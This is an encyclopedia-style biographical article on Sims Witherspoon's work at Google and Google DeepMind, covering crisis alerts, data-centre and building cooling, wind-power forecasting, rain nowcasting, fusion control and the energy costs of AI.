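# Sims Witherspoon: career and climate work at Google DeepMind

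## From Google's Crisis Response team to climate lead at DeepMind

Sims Witherspoon has led climate work at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Google formed the laboratory in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a British AI company it already owned, with its research group Google Brain. Witherspoon worked on emergency alerts at Google before joining DeepMind in about 2018. She also co-founded the Centre for AI & Climate, which promotes the use of AI in climate policy and business.

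Most public information about her career comes from short speaker biographies published by conferences and broadcasters. The fullest is *Sims Witherspoon*, from the 2025 edition of Singapore International Energy Week (SIEW), an annual energy conference. Whole sentences of it match the biography that NPR (2024), the American public broadcaster, ran with a radio segment about her, so the two count as one source, probably a text that Witherspoon or her employer supplied. Neither mentions her education or any job before Google, and no other public source does.

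### Crisis Response and SOS Alerts

Both biographies describe Witherspoon as "a founding member" of Google's Crisis Response team, which builds tools that give people information during disasters. The only product they name is SOS Alerts, which the Independent covered on 26 July 2017 in *Google SOS Alerts help keep users safe during a disaster* (Sulleyman, 2017).

An SOS Alert is a panel at the top of Google's search results. People who search for a disaster or its location see maps, news stories and, where available, emergency phone numbers, official websites and translations of useful phrases. Google said at the launch that people near the event may also get a phone notification, while people further away get an overview and sometimes a way to donate. Google Maps shows an icon that opens a card with similar contacts, road closures and transit updates.

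According to Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs*, teams around the world collect content for the alerts from government agencies, first responders, news outlets and charities. Before showing an alert, Google considers internet connectivity in the affected area, the official information available and the impact on the ground. At the launch, Google named the Red Cross, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Philippine weather agency among its partners.

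The product spread quickly. In Google's *Sounding the Alarm*, an article written after Hurricane Florence in 2018, the company counted more than 200 crises in which the team had activated its tools since SOS Alerts began, and more than 1.5 billion views of the information. (The same article puts the launch in autumn 2017, a little later than the press coverage.)

The meaning of "founding member" is harder to establish because the team has no single founding date. Google traces its first alert to 2010, when engineers in Israel saw a fire in the Carmel Mountains, found nothing about it online, and put emergency information into Search within hours. Google's *Response Efforts* web page, archived by a university library in September 2012, already describes a "Google Crisis Response team" building resource pages, crisis maps and a tool for finding missing people. Google's *Impact* dates Public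 Alerts, the forerunner of SOS Alerts, to 2012. Yet in 2018 Google wrote that Crisis Response had existed "in various forms over the past decade" and was "now an official team" of more than 100 people.

Witherspoon could have helped start either the loose early effort or the official team that grew out of it, though the official team seems more likely. A 2025 article credits her with "over a decade" at Google, which puts her there by the spring of 2015. That would be an odd way to describe someone who had arrived by 2010, but it doesn't rule out the earlier date. Her title on the team, her dates there and her part in SOS Alerts are all undocumented. The biographies credit SOS Alerts to the team, so they don't support crediting it to her personally.

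### The move to DeepMind

No public source states when Witherspoon joined DeepMind, so this date also has to be inferred. Ross (2025), in *Google DeepMind's climate leader reveals top tips to maximise AI*, wrote on 22 May 2025 that Witherspoon had worked for Google for over a decade and for DeepMind for the past seven years. Counting back gives the spring of 2018, but "seven years" may be a round number, so late 2017 or late 2018 would also fit.

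Witherspoon was at DeepMind by 14 June 2019. Climate Change AI's *ICML 2019 Workshop* (2019) lists her as a speaker on that date, with DeepMind as her affiliation. Climate Change AI is a non-profit that brings together people working on machine learning and climate, and ICML is one of the main machine-learning conferences.

The decade at Google seems to include Witherspoon's DeepMind years, since both companies belonged to Alphabet. If so, she spent at least three years elsewhere in Google before joining DeepMind. Her reason for moving is not on record. In 2018 Crisis Response was starting to use machine learning, in a pilot that forecast floods on the Ganges, but nothing connects her with that pilot.

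### From program manager to climate lead

Her first documented title at DeepMind was program manager. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) introduced her that way in its 27 August 2019 episode about taking AI out of the laboratory.

A program manager coordinates a project's people, partners and schedule, while researchers design its models. The job matters in a laboratory that wants to try its algorithms on real equipment, because someone has to find an equipment owner willing to take part, get the owner's data to the researchers, settle what would count as success, and keep engineers in both organisations on the same timetable.

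It is also a different job from product management, which involves deciding what to build and for which customers. Juliet Rothenberg led DeepMind's enterprise product management team, with a focus on industrial efficiency and renewable energy, according to her speaker biography for the Aspen Ideas festival.

Both names appear on a November 2022 paper about cooling commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) has 36 authors from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, and Witherspoon is the 32nd. Large engineering papers often credit the people who made a trial possible along with those who designed the method, so her listing is good evidence that she worked on the project but weak evidence that she worked on the algorithm.

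By 21 July 2023 she had a broader post. Google DeepMind called her "our climate & sustainability lead" in *Using AI to fight climate change* (2023). She took over the role between August 2019 and that date, but exactly when is unknown.

Google DeepMind has not published a description of the job, but the same post gives a fair idea of it. According to the post, researchers need representative data, partners who know the field, guidance on regulation and real-world test sites to build useful systems. The post ends with an invitation to climate scientists and industry experts to bring their problems to the climate and sustainability team. Obtaining the data, partners, guidance and test sites is program management on a larger scale, with the added task of choosing which problems to take on.

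The post covers rainfall forecasts with the UK Met Office, wildlife monitoring, industrial cooling, wind power, and the control of plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It credits only the wind project to the climate and sustainability team by name, so the whole list should not be treated as Witherspoon's portfolio.

In May 2025 Ross gave her title as Climate Action Lead. The Singapore biography from the same year uses that title in the heading and Climate & Sustainability Lead in the text. That suggests a new name for the same post more than a promotion.

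None of Witherspoon's documented job titles is a research title, but NPR called her "a researcher", and Ross quotes her describing herself as "an applied AI climate scientist". She may well use that phrase loosely, to mean someone who applies AI to climate problems.

The heading of the Singapore biography also gives her affiliation as the "Google DeepMind Institute", but there is no sign that such a body exists. The text below the heading uses "Google DeepMind", which was still the name on the organisation's own website in November 2026. The conference's organisers probably made a mistake in the heading.

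It is unclear whether Witherspoon still held the post in late 2026. The last evidence that she did dates from 2025, and no later source confirms it or reports her departure. AGCI's undated biography *Drew Purves* describes Purves, a Google DeepMind research scientist, as co-leading "a new sustainability program" there, but does not mention Witherspoon. The programme could have replaced her team, absorbed it or run alongside it.

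### The Centre for AI & Climate

While working at DeepMind, Witherspoon co-founded the Centre for AI & Climate. Its founding date is not public, but it was active by November 2021. Its stated mission is to connect people in technology, policy and business so that climate projects adopt data science and AI faster. A directory entry, *Centre for AI & Climate* (2024), calls it a "facilitator and incubator", which fits an organisation that connects others and does not develop its own AI systems.

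The other known co-founder, Peter Clutton-Brock, came from government. According to Future Care Capital, he worked on energy and climate change at the UK Treasury and two other departments, where he helped design the UK Green Investment Bank and the UN's Green Climate Fund. How he and Witherspoon divided the Centre's work is not known.

The Centre's best-documented product is a report for governments. The Global Partnership on AI, then a group of 18 countries and the European Union, commissioned it, and the Centre wrote it with Climate Change AI. They presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference, on 8 November 2021. The report makes 48 recommendations, according to the announcement, Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021).

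Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change and AI*, sort the recommendations into three groups:

- **Helping useful projects along.** Governments should set up data task forces in the sectors that matter most for the climate, open data portals, and put AI experts into climate policy teams. They should choose research projects for their likely effect on the climate and not for the technology.
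- **Limiting the harm AI does.** AI can raise emissions directly, for example when a company uses it for a polluting activity. It can raise them indirectly by increasing demand, and through the energy and materials that computing requires. The authors want governments to avoid funding uses that work against climate goals, and to buy AI services only from companies with a net zero target that covers their supply chains.
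- **Building skills and oversight.** This means training for officials and industry, standards for measuring AI's effect on emissions, and money for independent assessors.

In the foreword, Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe of the Global Partnership ask governments to reject "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology will solve our problems for us. The same belief is rejected in Witherspoon's biography, which uses nearly the same word.

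Despite that resemblance, Witherspoon is not an author of the report. The four lead authors are Clutton-Brock for the Centre, and David Rolnick, Priya Donti and Lynn Kaack for Climate Change AI. Witherspoon co-founded one of the two organisations behind the report and is one of 45 people whom the lead authors thank individually for "providing input", though the report does not specify what hers was.

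The report's acknowledgments give the Centre as Witherspoon's only affiliation, although she was working at DeepMind at the time. Another contributor from the Centre is listed with his employer as well. The report includes a favourable case study of DeepMind's data-centre cooling. There is no evidence that Witherspoon wrote or proposed it, but the acknowledgments do not show that she worked for the company.

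The report identified access to data as a bottleneck. As a follow-up, CEIMIA, a Canadian centre of expertise in AI that had supported the project, described plans for a "net zero data space", including standard labels to make relevant datasets easier to find. Witherspoon has no documented role in that work.

### Public appearances

Witherspoon's talks are better documented than her daily work. She gave the best known, *Can AI help solve the climate crisis?*, in 2023 at TED Countdown, TED's climate programme, using wind power as the case study. The table lists her main appearances in order.

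| Date | Appearance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2019 | Invited talk on DeepMind's energy work, and a panel, at the ICML climate workshop in Long Beach, California | Climate Change AI |
| 27 August 2019 | Interview in episode 5 of DeepMind's podcast, "Out of the lab" | DeepMind |
| 2023, by 21 July | Talk at TED Countdown | Google DeepMind |
| 2024 | Segment of TED Radio Hour, in the episode "Our tech has a climate problem" | NPR |
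| 2025, by 22 May | Debate at the Innovation Zero World Congress, London | Ross |
| 2025 | Speaker at Singapore International Energy Week | SIEW |

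## The energy projects: data-centre cooling and wind forecasting

DeepMind was working on energy before Witherspoon joined, starting with the cooling of Google's data centres. The pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat from the computers use a lot of electricity. The best setting for each piece of equipment depends on the weather, the heat load and the other settings, so it is hard to write fixed rules that work well in all conditions.

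### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind used neural networks, which are models that learn patterns from examples, to predict the effects of different settings before choosing among them. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes training the networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and power use. One set of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid settings that would breach the plant's limits.

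This first version only made recommendations, which staff carried out. In a test at a working data centre, it cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. Overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, fell by 15 percent. The building's total consumption fell by much less. If a data centre used 20 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing, a 15 percent cut would bring the 20 down to 17 and reduce total consumption by 2.5 percent.

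By August 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explained that operators had found the recommendations too much work to carry out by hand. Every five minutes, the new version read the sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the action with the lowest predicted use that met the safety limits. A local control system checked the choice against its own limits, and operators could take back control at any time.

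Gamble and Gao reported average savings of about 30 percent, up from 12 percent when direct control began nine months earlier. The 40 percent saving from 2016 came from a test at one site, and DeepMind had deliberately kept the automatic version within a narrower range of settings for safety, so the lower average doesn't mean the system had got worse. The 30 percent is relative to the data centres' own past performance, so other changes at the sites could explain part of it.

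### Trials in commercial buildings

The later trials in commercial buildings had a better design. Luo and colleagues ran them with Trane at two sites: a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions which choices earn a reward, in this case lower energy use.

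Every five minutes, the system took in 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. It discarded those it predicted would break a limit, such as one on water temperature, and usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. If none remained, the plant went back to its ordinary rule-based controller. Ten neural networks made each prediction. When their predictions differed, the system treated the combination as uncertain and ranked it lower. About 5 percent of the time, however, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn from it.

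The ordinary controller had rarely varied some of its settings, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore those settings. The engineers eventually trained only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. A real plant produced only about 300 new examples a day. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated cooling system on which researchers could test AI control methods, and compares it with data from a large real one.

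To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and Trane's controller for three months at each site. They threw out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the complex, while keeping to the comfort limits about as well as Trane's controller.

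Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trials, so the savings over an average plant could be larger. But the AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little spare capacity, and the trials took place mostly in milder conditions. They also covered only two sites, a small sample. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

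### How the wind system works

The wind project used prediction to make wind power easier to schedule. Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand at every moment. A wind farm's owner can't promise a set amount of power for a given hour tomorrow, as a coal plant's owner can, because the wind is uncertain. Power scheduled in advance is often worth more to the grid, so a good forecast can raise the value of wind power without any change to the turbines.

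Google and DeepMind announced the project on 26 February 2019 in *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy*. The post appeared with the same main text on Google's blog (Witherspoon and Fadrhonc, 2019) and DeepMind's website (Elkin and Witherspoon, 2019). The project had started in 2018 with wind farms in the central United States that have a total capacity of 700 megawatts and together generate about as much electricity as a medium-sized city needs.

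The system worked in three steps:

1. A neural network learned how weather forecasts related to turbine output, using widely available forecasts and the farms' past production data.
2. The network used new forecasts to predict the farms' output 36 hours ahead.
3. A second model turned the predictions into recommended day-ahead commitments, which are promises to deliver a set amount of electricity in each hour of the following day.

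The 36-hour forecast suits this kind of market because a promise made at noon for the whole of the next day extends 36 hours ahead.

Google DeepMind later described the work as a 2019 collaboration at one "Google-owned wind farm". The original announcement refers to several farms and a 2018 start, and is probably more reliable on these details because people then working on the project wrote it.

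### What the 20 percent measures

The project's best-known result is that machine learning raised the value of Google's wind energy by "roughly 20 percent". Witherspoon and Fadrhonc gave the baseline as selling the power with no time-based commitments to the grid. The figure refers to monetary value, not to forecast accuracy or the amount of electricity the turbines produced.

To take invented prices, suppose uncommitted power sells for $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and power promised a day ahead sells for $25. A wind farm that delivers less than it promised still collects $25 for every MWh promised, but must buy the missing power at $40.

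| Promised | Delivered | Income with the promise | Income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MWh | 90 MWh | $2,100 | $1,800 |
| 100 MWh | 70 MWh | $1,300 | $1,400 |
| 90 MWh | 90 MWh | $2,250 | $1,800 |

In the first row, the farm collects $2,500 for its promise and spends $400 on the missing 10 MWh. In the second, it spends $1,200 on the missing 30 MWh and would have earned more by promising nothing. If the farm promises 100 MWh and delivers 75 MWh, it earns the same as it would have with no promise.

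At the same prices, a forecast alone isn't enough to decide how much to promise. Promising one more MWh earns an extra $5 if the turbines produce it, but loses $15 if they don't, because the farm sells at $25 and has to buy at $40. The extra promise is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of producing that MWh is above 75 percent. The farm should often promise less than its most likely output, and the commitment model has to calculate how much less.

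The example also shows that the measured gain from a forecast depends on the baseline. When the farm delivers 90 MWh, it still earns $300 more with a forecast that was 10 MWh too high than it would by making no promise, a gain of 17 percent. With a perfect forecast it earns $450 more, or 25 percent. But a farm that already made promises using the worse forecast would gain only $150 by switching to the perfect one, or about 7 percent.

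DeepMind's 20 percent figure has the same limitation. Some of the gain came from making commitments at all and some from better forecasts, but the announcement doesn't give the share from each. Working that out would require knowing what the same farms would have earned by making commitments with an ordinary forecast. The announcement also omits the forecast error, the electricity prices and the length of the period measured.

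According to its description on DeepMind's website, the chart that accompanied the announcement compares a farm using machine learning with "a typical wind farm", and the gain comes from better prediction of wind output and of electricity supply and demand, "plus operational savings". If the chart shows the same 20 percent, some of the gain may not have come from forecasting or commitments.

A different version of the claim appeared in 2023. According to a machine-generated summary of Witherspoon's TED talk, the system performed "20 percent better than Google's existing systems", and a second automatic summary has almost the same wording. This suggests that she said something close to it, though such summaries make mistakes (the French energy company ENGIE appears as "OMG" in the second).

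The two versions could be consistent if Google had previously sold this power without commitments, but that is unconfirmed. Otherwise, they describe different comparisons. The summaries also put the figure next to a point about forecast accuracy, so it's easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy. The 2019 version is safer to use because Witherspoon co-wrote it at the time and it specifies the baseline. The abstract of her conference talk that June, *ML vs. Climate Change, Applications in Energy at DeepMind* (Witherspoon, 2019), also gives the figure with nearly the same baseline.

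News coverage reported the 20 percent figure less carefully. In *Google's DeepMind AI Can Predict Wind Farm Energy Output*, published in Fortune the day after the announcement, Reints (2019) repeated the figure without its baseline. Energy Connects' *Google and France's Engie Team Up to Accelerate Wind Power* attributed the figure to early tests "on Google's data centers".

### The Google Cloud product and the ENGIE pilot

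Google Cloud, the company's business computing division, tried to turn the system into a product. ENGIE (2022) announced on 1 June 2022 that it would work with Google Cloud on a pilot to predict how much wind power ENGIE should sell, on which market and at what price. This task is wider than recommending hourly commitments because it includes choosing between markets.

ENGIE was the first customer and planned to start with its wind farms in Germany. *Wind in the Forecast* gives the number of farms as 13. Larry Cochrane, who ran Google Cloud's energy business, called the product "a trading recommendations tool", Energy Connects reported, and said the companies would expand it across Europe if the pilot succeeded.

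In Bloomberg's *How Wind-Prediction Tech Will Change Clean Energy* (2022), Nathaniel Bullard of the energy research company BNEF considered what ENGIE might gain from the forecasts. ENGIE could use them cautiously, to schedule other power plants for hours of low wind, or more boldly, to take on more market risk, for example by promising power further ahead or selling more of it when prices were very high. Bullard thought the companies could settle the technical questions fairly easily between themselves, but that questions about market rules would take longer, such as whether regulators would let wind producers expose themselves fully to market prices. A regulator might even forbid the technology after deciding that it couldn't evaluate it.

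In July 2023, more than a year after the announcement, Google DeepMind wrote that Google Cloud was still developing the product and that ENGIE was piloting it. No later mention of the pilot is known, and no results appear to be public, so it is unclear whether ENGIE was still using the system in 2026 or ever used it beyond the pilot.

In undated slides, Rynger, of Google, presented a similar Google Cloud product called Grid Intelligence, which combined weather and past market data to recommend day-ahead trades. This may have been the product ENGIE tested, or a later version of it.

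By March 2025 Google Cloud was also selling weather forecasts. Axios' *Google Cloud unveils AI-powered weather predictions* (2025) reported that it offered two models under the name WeatherNext, with energy companies as key customers. Google hoped these companies would use the forecasts to plan for swings in supply and demand and to decide where to build wind and solar farms. There is no sign that WeatherNext grew out of the wind product or replaced it.

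### Witherspoon's part

Witherspoon's role is best documented in the wind project. She co-wrote both versions of the 2019 announcement, the one on Google's blog with Will Fadrhonc, then Google's Carbon Free Energy Program Lead, and the one on DeepMind's website with Carl Elkin. She also presented the results at the ICML workshop in 2019 and in her 2023 TED talk.

Her day-to-day work is less clear. According to the second summary of her TED talk, the team included research scientists, engineers, a product manager, a program manager and an impact analyst. Witherspoon was a program manager in 2019, so that was probably her role, although the same summary calls her an "AI product manager". It is not publicly known who designed the models, who persuaded Google's energy staff to let DeepMind test on their wind farms, or who chose the baseline.

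There is less evidence that she worked on cooling. The 2016 work came before she joined DeepMind, and her name isn't on the 2018 post, published around the time she arrived. She presented the data-centre results in 2019, but that doesn't show that she worked on them. Her clearest link to cooling is two papers from 2022. She is one of many authors on the paper about the building trials, and the 11th of 12 on the paper about a simulated cooling system. The shorter list may mean she was more closely involved in the simulation, but her position on it doesn't show what she contributed.

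## Witherspoon's advice on using AI for climate problems

Witherspoon advises organisations that want to use AI on a climate problem to define the problem, get suitable data, set a benchmark (a measure and a target that show whether the system is good enough to use) and find a partner willing to test it. She gave the first three steps at the Innovation Zero conference in London in May 2025 and discussed partners in her 2023 TED talk. Ross quotes the 2025 remarks directly, but the details of the TED talk come from the automatic summaries.

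### Three uses for AI

In both talks, Witherspoon named three ways AI can help: understanding climate change, optimising the systems people already depend on, and speeding up the science behind new technology. Google DeepMind organised its July 2023 post the same way. She is not an author of the research papers behind the post's rain and fusion examples.

The rain project, an example of understanding, produced a model that forecasts rainfall up to 90 minutes ahead. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues trained it with the UK Met Office on British radar images from 2016 to 2018, as they report in *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021). The model takes the last four images, which cover 20 minutes, and generates the next 18, one for every five minutes.

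Earlier neural networks produced blurrier maps the further ahead they forecast, which hid heavy showers. To prevent this, the researchers trained the model against two other networks, one trained to distinguish its images from real ones and the other to do the same with whole sequences. This penalized blurred or jumpy forecasts. A third part of the score kept the average of the model's forecasts close to the rain that fell at each point. Without it, the forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming that the rain would stay where it was.

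The researchers then asked 56 Met Office forecasters to rank forecasts of rain in 2019 from the new model and two other methods, without saying which was which. The forecasters put the new model first in 89 percent of medium-rain cases and 90 percent of heavy-rain cases. Those who preferred another method said the new model let heavy rain fade too much by the 90-minute mark and had trouble with isolated showers.

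By 2026 other researchers were using the model as a benchmark for their own models. *GenONet* (2026) found that the model's forecasts lost coherence at longer lead times, although the test ran to 180 minutes, twice the original model's range. *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* describes other systems that add wind information or weather-station readings to the radar data.

Google DeepMind has also worked on longer forecasts with GenCast, a model that predicts global weather 15 days ahead and outperformed a leading conventional system, according to *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026). Other parts of Google support climate work. In November 2026 Ai2, a US research institute, announced NeuralGCM+, an open-source model of the atmosphere and ocean, with money from Google.org and technical help from Google Research.

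The wind project, with its 20 percent gain in value, is the example of optimising. Witherspoon said in 2025 that AI suits this kind of work because it is software and can run on existing equipment.

Witherspoon's example of acceleration is nuclear fusion, a possible source of carbon-free electricity. Many fusion experiments use a tokamak, a vessel with magnetic coils that hold plasma (an extremely hot, electrically charged gas) away from the walls. Engineers usually design several controllers for the coils and have to rework them when they want a different plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss university EPFL.

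The network learned by trial and error in a simulator. It then ran on the real machine without further training, adjusting 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In the first test, the researchers aimed to keep the plasma's current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and its edge within 2 centimetres. Typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres.

In another test, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. The researchers thought ordinary controllers could probably do this too, but only after much more design work, so the main gain was saving engineers' time. The experiment does not show whether fusion can produce electricity at a reasonable cost.

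Work on TCV has continued. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues used machine learning to plan how to shut down a plasma. Four of them had also worked on the 2022 paper.

In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American startup. The company planned to use TORAX, Google's open-source plasma simulator, to prepare its SPARC reactor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). It expected to fully turn on SPARC in late 2026 or early 2027. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* includes the TCV experiment in the deal's background.

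SPARC is not due to show a net energy gain until later this decade, so fusion can do little to help meet the 2030 climate targets. Witherspoon called those targets "extremely ambitious" in 2025, though she thought at least some were achievable.

### Defining the problem

Witherspoon's first step is to state what the organisation wants to solve. She said in 2025 that some people discover at this point that "AI actually isn't the solution that they need" because something simpler would work. She also recommended finding someone who can translate the problem into mathematics.

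The plasma project is an example of that translation. The researchers measured how far properties of the plasma, such as its current and shape, were from their targets. They turned each difference into a score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores into a single reward. The network then learned whatever behaviour produced the highest reward. When the researchers specified only the plasma's position and current, the network produced a rounder plasma, which is easier to keep stable.

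That did no harm, but a gap in the problem statement could matter more elsewhere. A cooling system designed only to save energy could do so by letting a building get too warm.

A badly chosen problem can also lead to work of purely academic interest. For this reason, Witherspoon used her TED talk to ask experts in fields such as energy to bring their real problems to AI researchers. One warning sign is that nobody can name a decision that better predictions would change. In the wind project, that decision was how much electricity to promise for each hour of the next day.

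### Getting the data

In 2025, Witherspoon emphasised data most. She told organisations to clean it, put it in a standard format, and check that it is unbiased and representative of the problem.

The most obvious failure is that the data doesn't exist. Witherspoon said her team had often found that nobody had recorded some of the data a project needed. The organisation then has to start collecting it and wait "maybe six months, sometimes a year". Even that may be too short for some problems. The wind project used a few years of hourly records, and six months would have missed half the seasons.

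In other cases the data exists but its owner keeps it private. The wind team could get weather forecasts free or buy them, but the wind farms' operators owned the records of turbine output. In the TED talk, Witherspoon described similar gaps in agriculture and transport.

A simulator can sometimes replace missing records. Degrave and colleagues doubted that data from past TCV experiments was varied enough for training, and there was little or none for new plasma shapes. They could generate their own data by simulation because physicists have good equations for how a plasma moves in a magnetic field. Many climate problems, especially those that depend on human behaviour, have no simulator that reliable.

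Unrepresentative data is harder to notice than missing data. In the British radar images, about 89 percent of the points had no rain and less than 0.4 percent had more than 4 millimetres an hour. A model that always predicted dry weather would be right at most points but useless in a flood. Ravuri and colleagues therefore trained their model on a selection with more heavy rain. A dataset with too much rain can also mislead the evaluation of a model, according to *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026).

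Data from one country may also be a poor guide to another. *IRENE* (2026) presents a rain-forecasting model for Italy and compares it with a version of DeepMind's model trained on British radar. It warns that the DeepMind model's scores show how well it transfers to Italy, and that the same design might do better if trained on Italian data.

Google DeepMind and Climate Change AI have tried to reduce the data shortage by listing missing datasets that would help researchers apply AI to climate change. In July 2023 Google DeepMind said the list was unfinished and that it would publish the final version. In her TED talk that year, Witherspoon directed data owners to the list on Climate Change AI's website and asked them to share what they safely could. The two organisations also hosted a two-day event that covered gaps in climate data, according to Shift Alt's undated web page *AI for Climate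 Action*.

It is unclear whether the list has led any owner to release data. The list can help owners who didn't know that researchers needed certain records, but owners with commercial reasons for keeping them private would need another incentive.

### Setting a benchmark

The third step is to tell AI developers what would count as success. Witherspoon suggests asking how much better than the current method a tool would have to be for the organisation to invest in it. Without an answer, developers can report an improvement too small for anyone to act on.

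A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. For one storm over eastern Scotland, 93 percent of the Met Office forecasters preferred the new rain model, but two common accuracy scores didn't reflect the difference they saw. Blurred maps can do well on some standard scores despite being of little use to a forecaster. For forecasts 90 minutes ahead, one of the older neural networks turned radar data with a resolution of 1 kilometre into maps with an effective resolution of 32 kilometres. Comparing the scores with the judgment of people who would use the forecasts can reveal this problem.

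Expert rankings also have a weakness, because the Met Office forecasters could see how much rain had fallen when they made their choices, which they couldn't do in real work. *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (2025) describes a similar test in which 160 Chinese meteorologists ranked the Nowcast3D model best in 57 percent of assessments when they could see the outcome and in 51 percent when they couldn't. The lower figure is the better guide to how forecasters would judge the model at work.

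Witherspoon told the London audience that if an organisation publishes a problem, the data and the benchmarks, competitive machine-learning researchers "will line up to solve your problem". In her TED talk she suggested running competitions. The rain model's history gives her some support. DeepMind released a trained version, which the developers of *IRENE* used as a comparison. The Chinese team borrowed the expert-ranking method. Still, researchers can compete over a benchmark for years without any weather service adopting the results.

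### Finding a partner

To get a system into use, developers need a partner with real equipment and people who understand it. In the TED talk, Witherspoon said these experts can explain what the system has to do, which safety limits apply, how to measure its performance and whether an improvement is worth the cost. Her three points in 2025 did not include the need for a partner, perhaps because many of the organisations she was addressing would be the partners themselves.

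This step fails when nobody will take the risk. Witherspoon said wind-farm managers were reluctant to test AI on systems worth millions or billions of dollars. Google then offered its own wind farms. They made a good test site, but the project shows little about how to persuade an outside owner, because DeepMind and Google had the same parent company.

In the talk, Witherspoon also cited Open Climate Fix, a small British non-profit that worked with National Grid on forecasts she described as twice as accurate as the grid's previous ones.

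Real equipment also has faults that a simulator may leave out. On TCV, the power supplies could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction. The researchers penalised currents near zero during training, and the network learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current. To limit the risk to the machine, they also had a conventional controller start each plasma before the network took over, and penalised the network during training for exceeding the coils' limits.

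The published test of the rain model used past weather, so it doesn't show whether forecasters would issue better warnings during a live storm.

### Risks and energy use

Witherspoon said in her TED talk that AI is the wrong tool for many climate problems, and her biography from SIEW calls technology "only one tool among many". At Innovation Zero she said the benefits of AI "must always vastly outweigh the risks", which is a demanding standard. Ross's account of her remarks includes no figures showing that AI meets it.

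She also said in the TED talk that AI will have a carbon footprint until electricity grids run on clean energy. Emily Shuckburgh, a climate scientist who directs the University of Cambridge's climate initiative, was more critical at the 2025 conference, where she attacked "the hubris in much of the AI community" about energy consumption (Ross, 2025, *Climate scientist slams AI hubris and warns over the ethics of data*). She said that people who use AI for climate research try to design models that need little energy.

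Shuckburgh's students use AI to predict heatwaves and floods, and she expects it to transform many climate solutions. Ross does not quote her criticising Google or Witherspoon by name. Shuckburgh and Witherspoon agree that AI's energy use is a problem, but in her remark about clean grids Witherspoon looks to the electricity supply for the solution, while Shuckburgh also wants developers to use less energy.

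Shuckburgh said AI data centres already used a single-digit percentage of the world's electricity. In *Why AI Consumes So Much Energy*, an undated Kleinman Center for Energy Policy interview, a speaker from the chipmaker Nvidia said that all data centres used 1 to 2 percent, and that AI accounted for about 12 percent of that. On those numbers, AI alone used 0.12 to 0.24 percent of the world's electricity, so Shuckburgh's figure fits data centres as a whole better than it fits AI.

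The forecasts give her concern more support. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity demand would more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours, more than Japan uses. It expected AI to be the biggest cause of the increase.

Models like the rain forecaster need very little of this electricity. Ravuri and colleagues trained the forecaster in a week on 16 cores of Google's AI chips, and it produces a forecast in about a second on one graphics processor. Witherspoon's standard looks easy to meet for a model that small. It is much harder to judge whether Google as a whole meets it, because the company also runs AI in products unrelated to the climate.

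The main results of her three examples don't settle the question either, because they measure the quality of rain forecasts, the value of wind power and the precision of plasma control rather than amounts of carbon. Witherspoon did explain that better wind forecasts could reduce emissions, because the grid has to buy backup power, often from fossil fuels, when a forecast is too high. But the 20 percent figure can't show how much backup power the project avoided.

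Google argues that AI's demand for electricity can help pay for clean energy. Lucia Tian, its head of clean energy and decarbonisation technologies, said at a conference reported by Princeton University that early investments in technologies such as geothermal power, small nuclear reactors and long-duration storage could make them cheaper for everyone.

Fusion is another of these bets. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems since 2021 and agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from its first commercial plant, according to Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS Announce Research Partnership*. At full power all year, that capacity would supply about 1.75 TWh, less than 0.2 percent of the demand projected for data centres in 2030.

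Whether Tian is right depends on what companies build to meet the new demand. On KQED, the economist Meghan Busse discussed whether AI will lock in decades of extra fossil fuel use or speed up investment in clean energy, and the answer depended largely on how companies build and power AI. Outsiders can't easily compare companies on this. In the National Academies' *Exploring How to Power AI Sustainably* (2025), a speaker named Elsworth said that customers want data-centre providers to be more open about emissions but that companies haven't agreed on a consistent way to report them.
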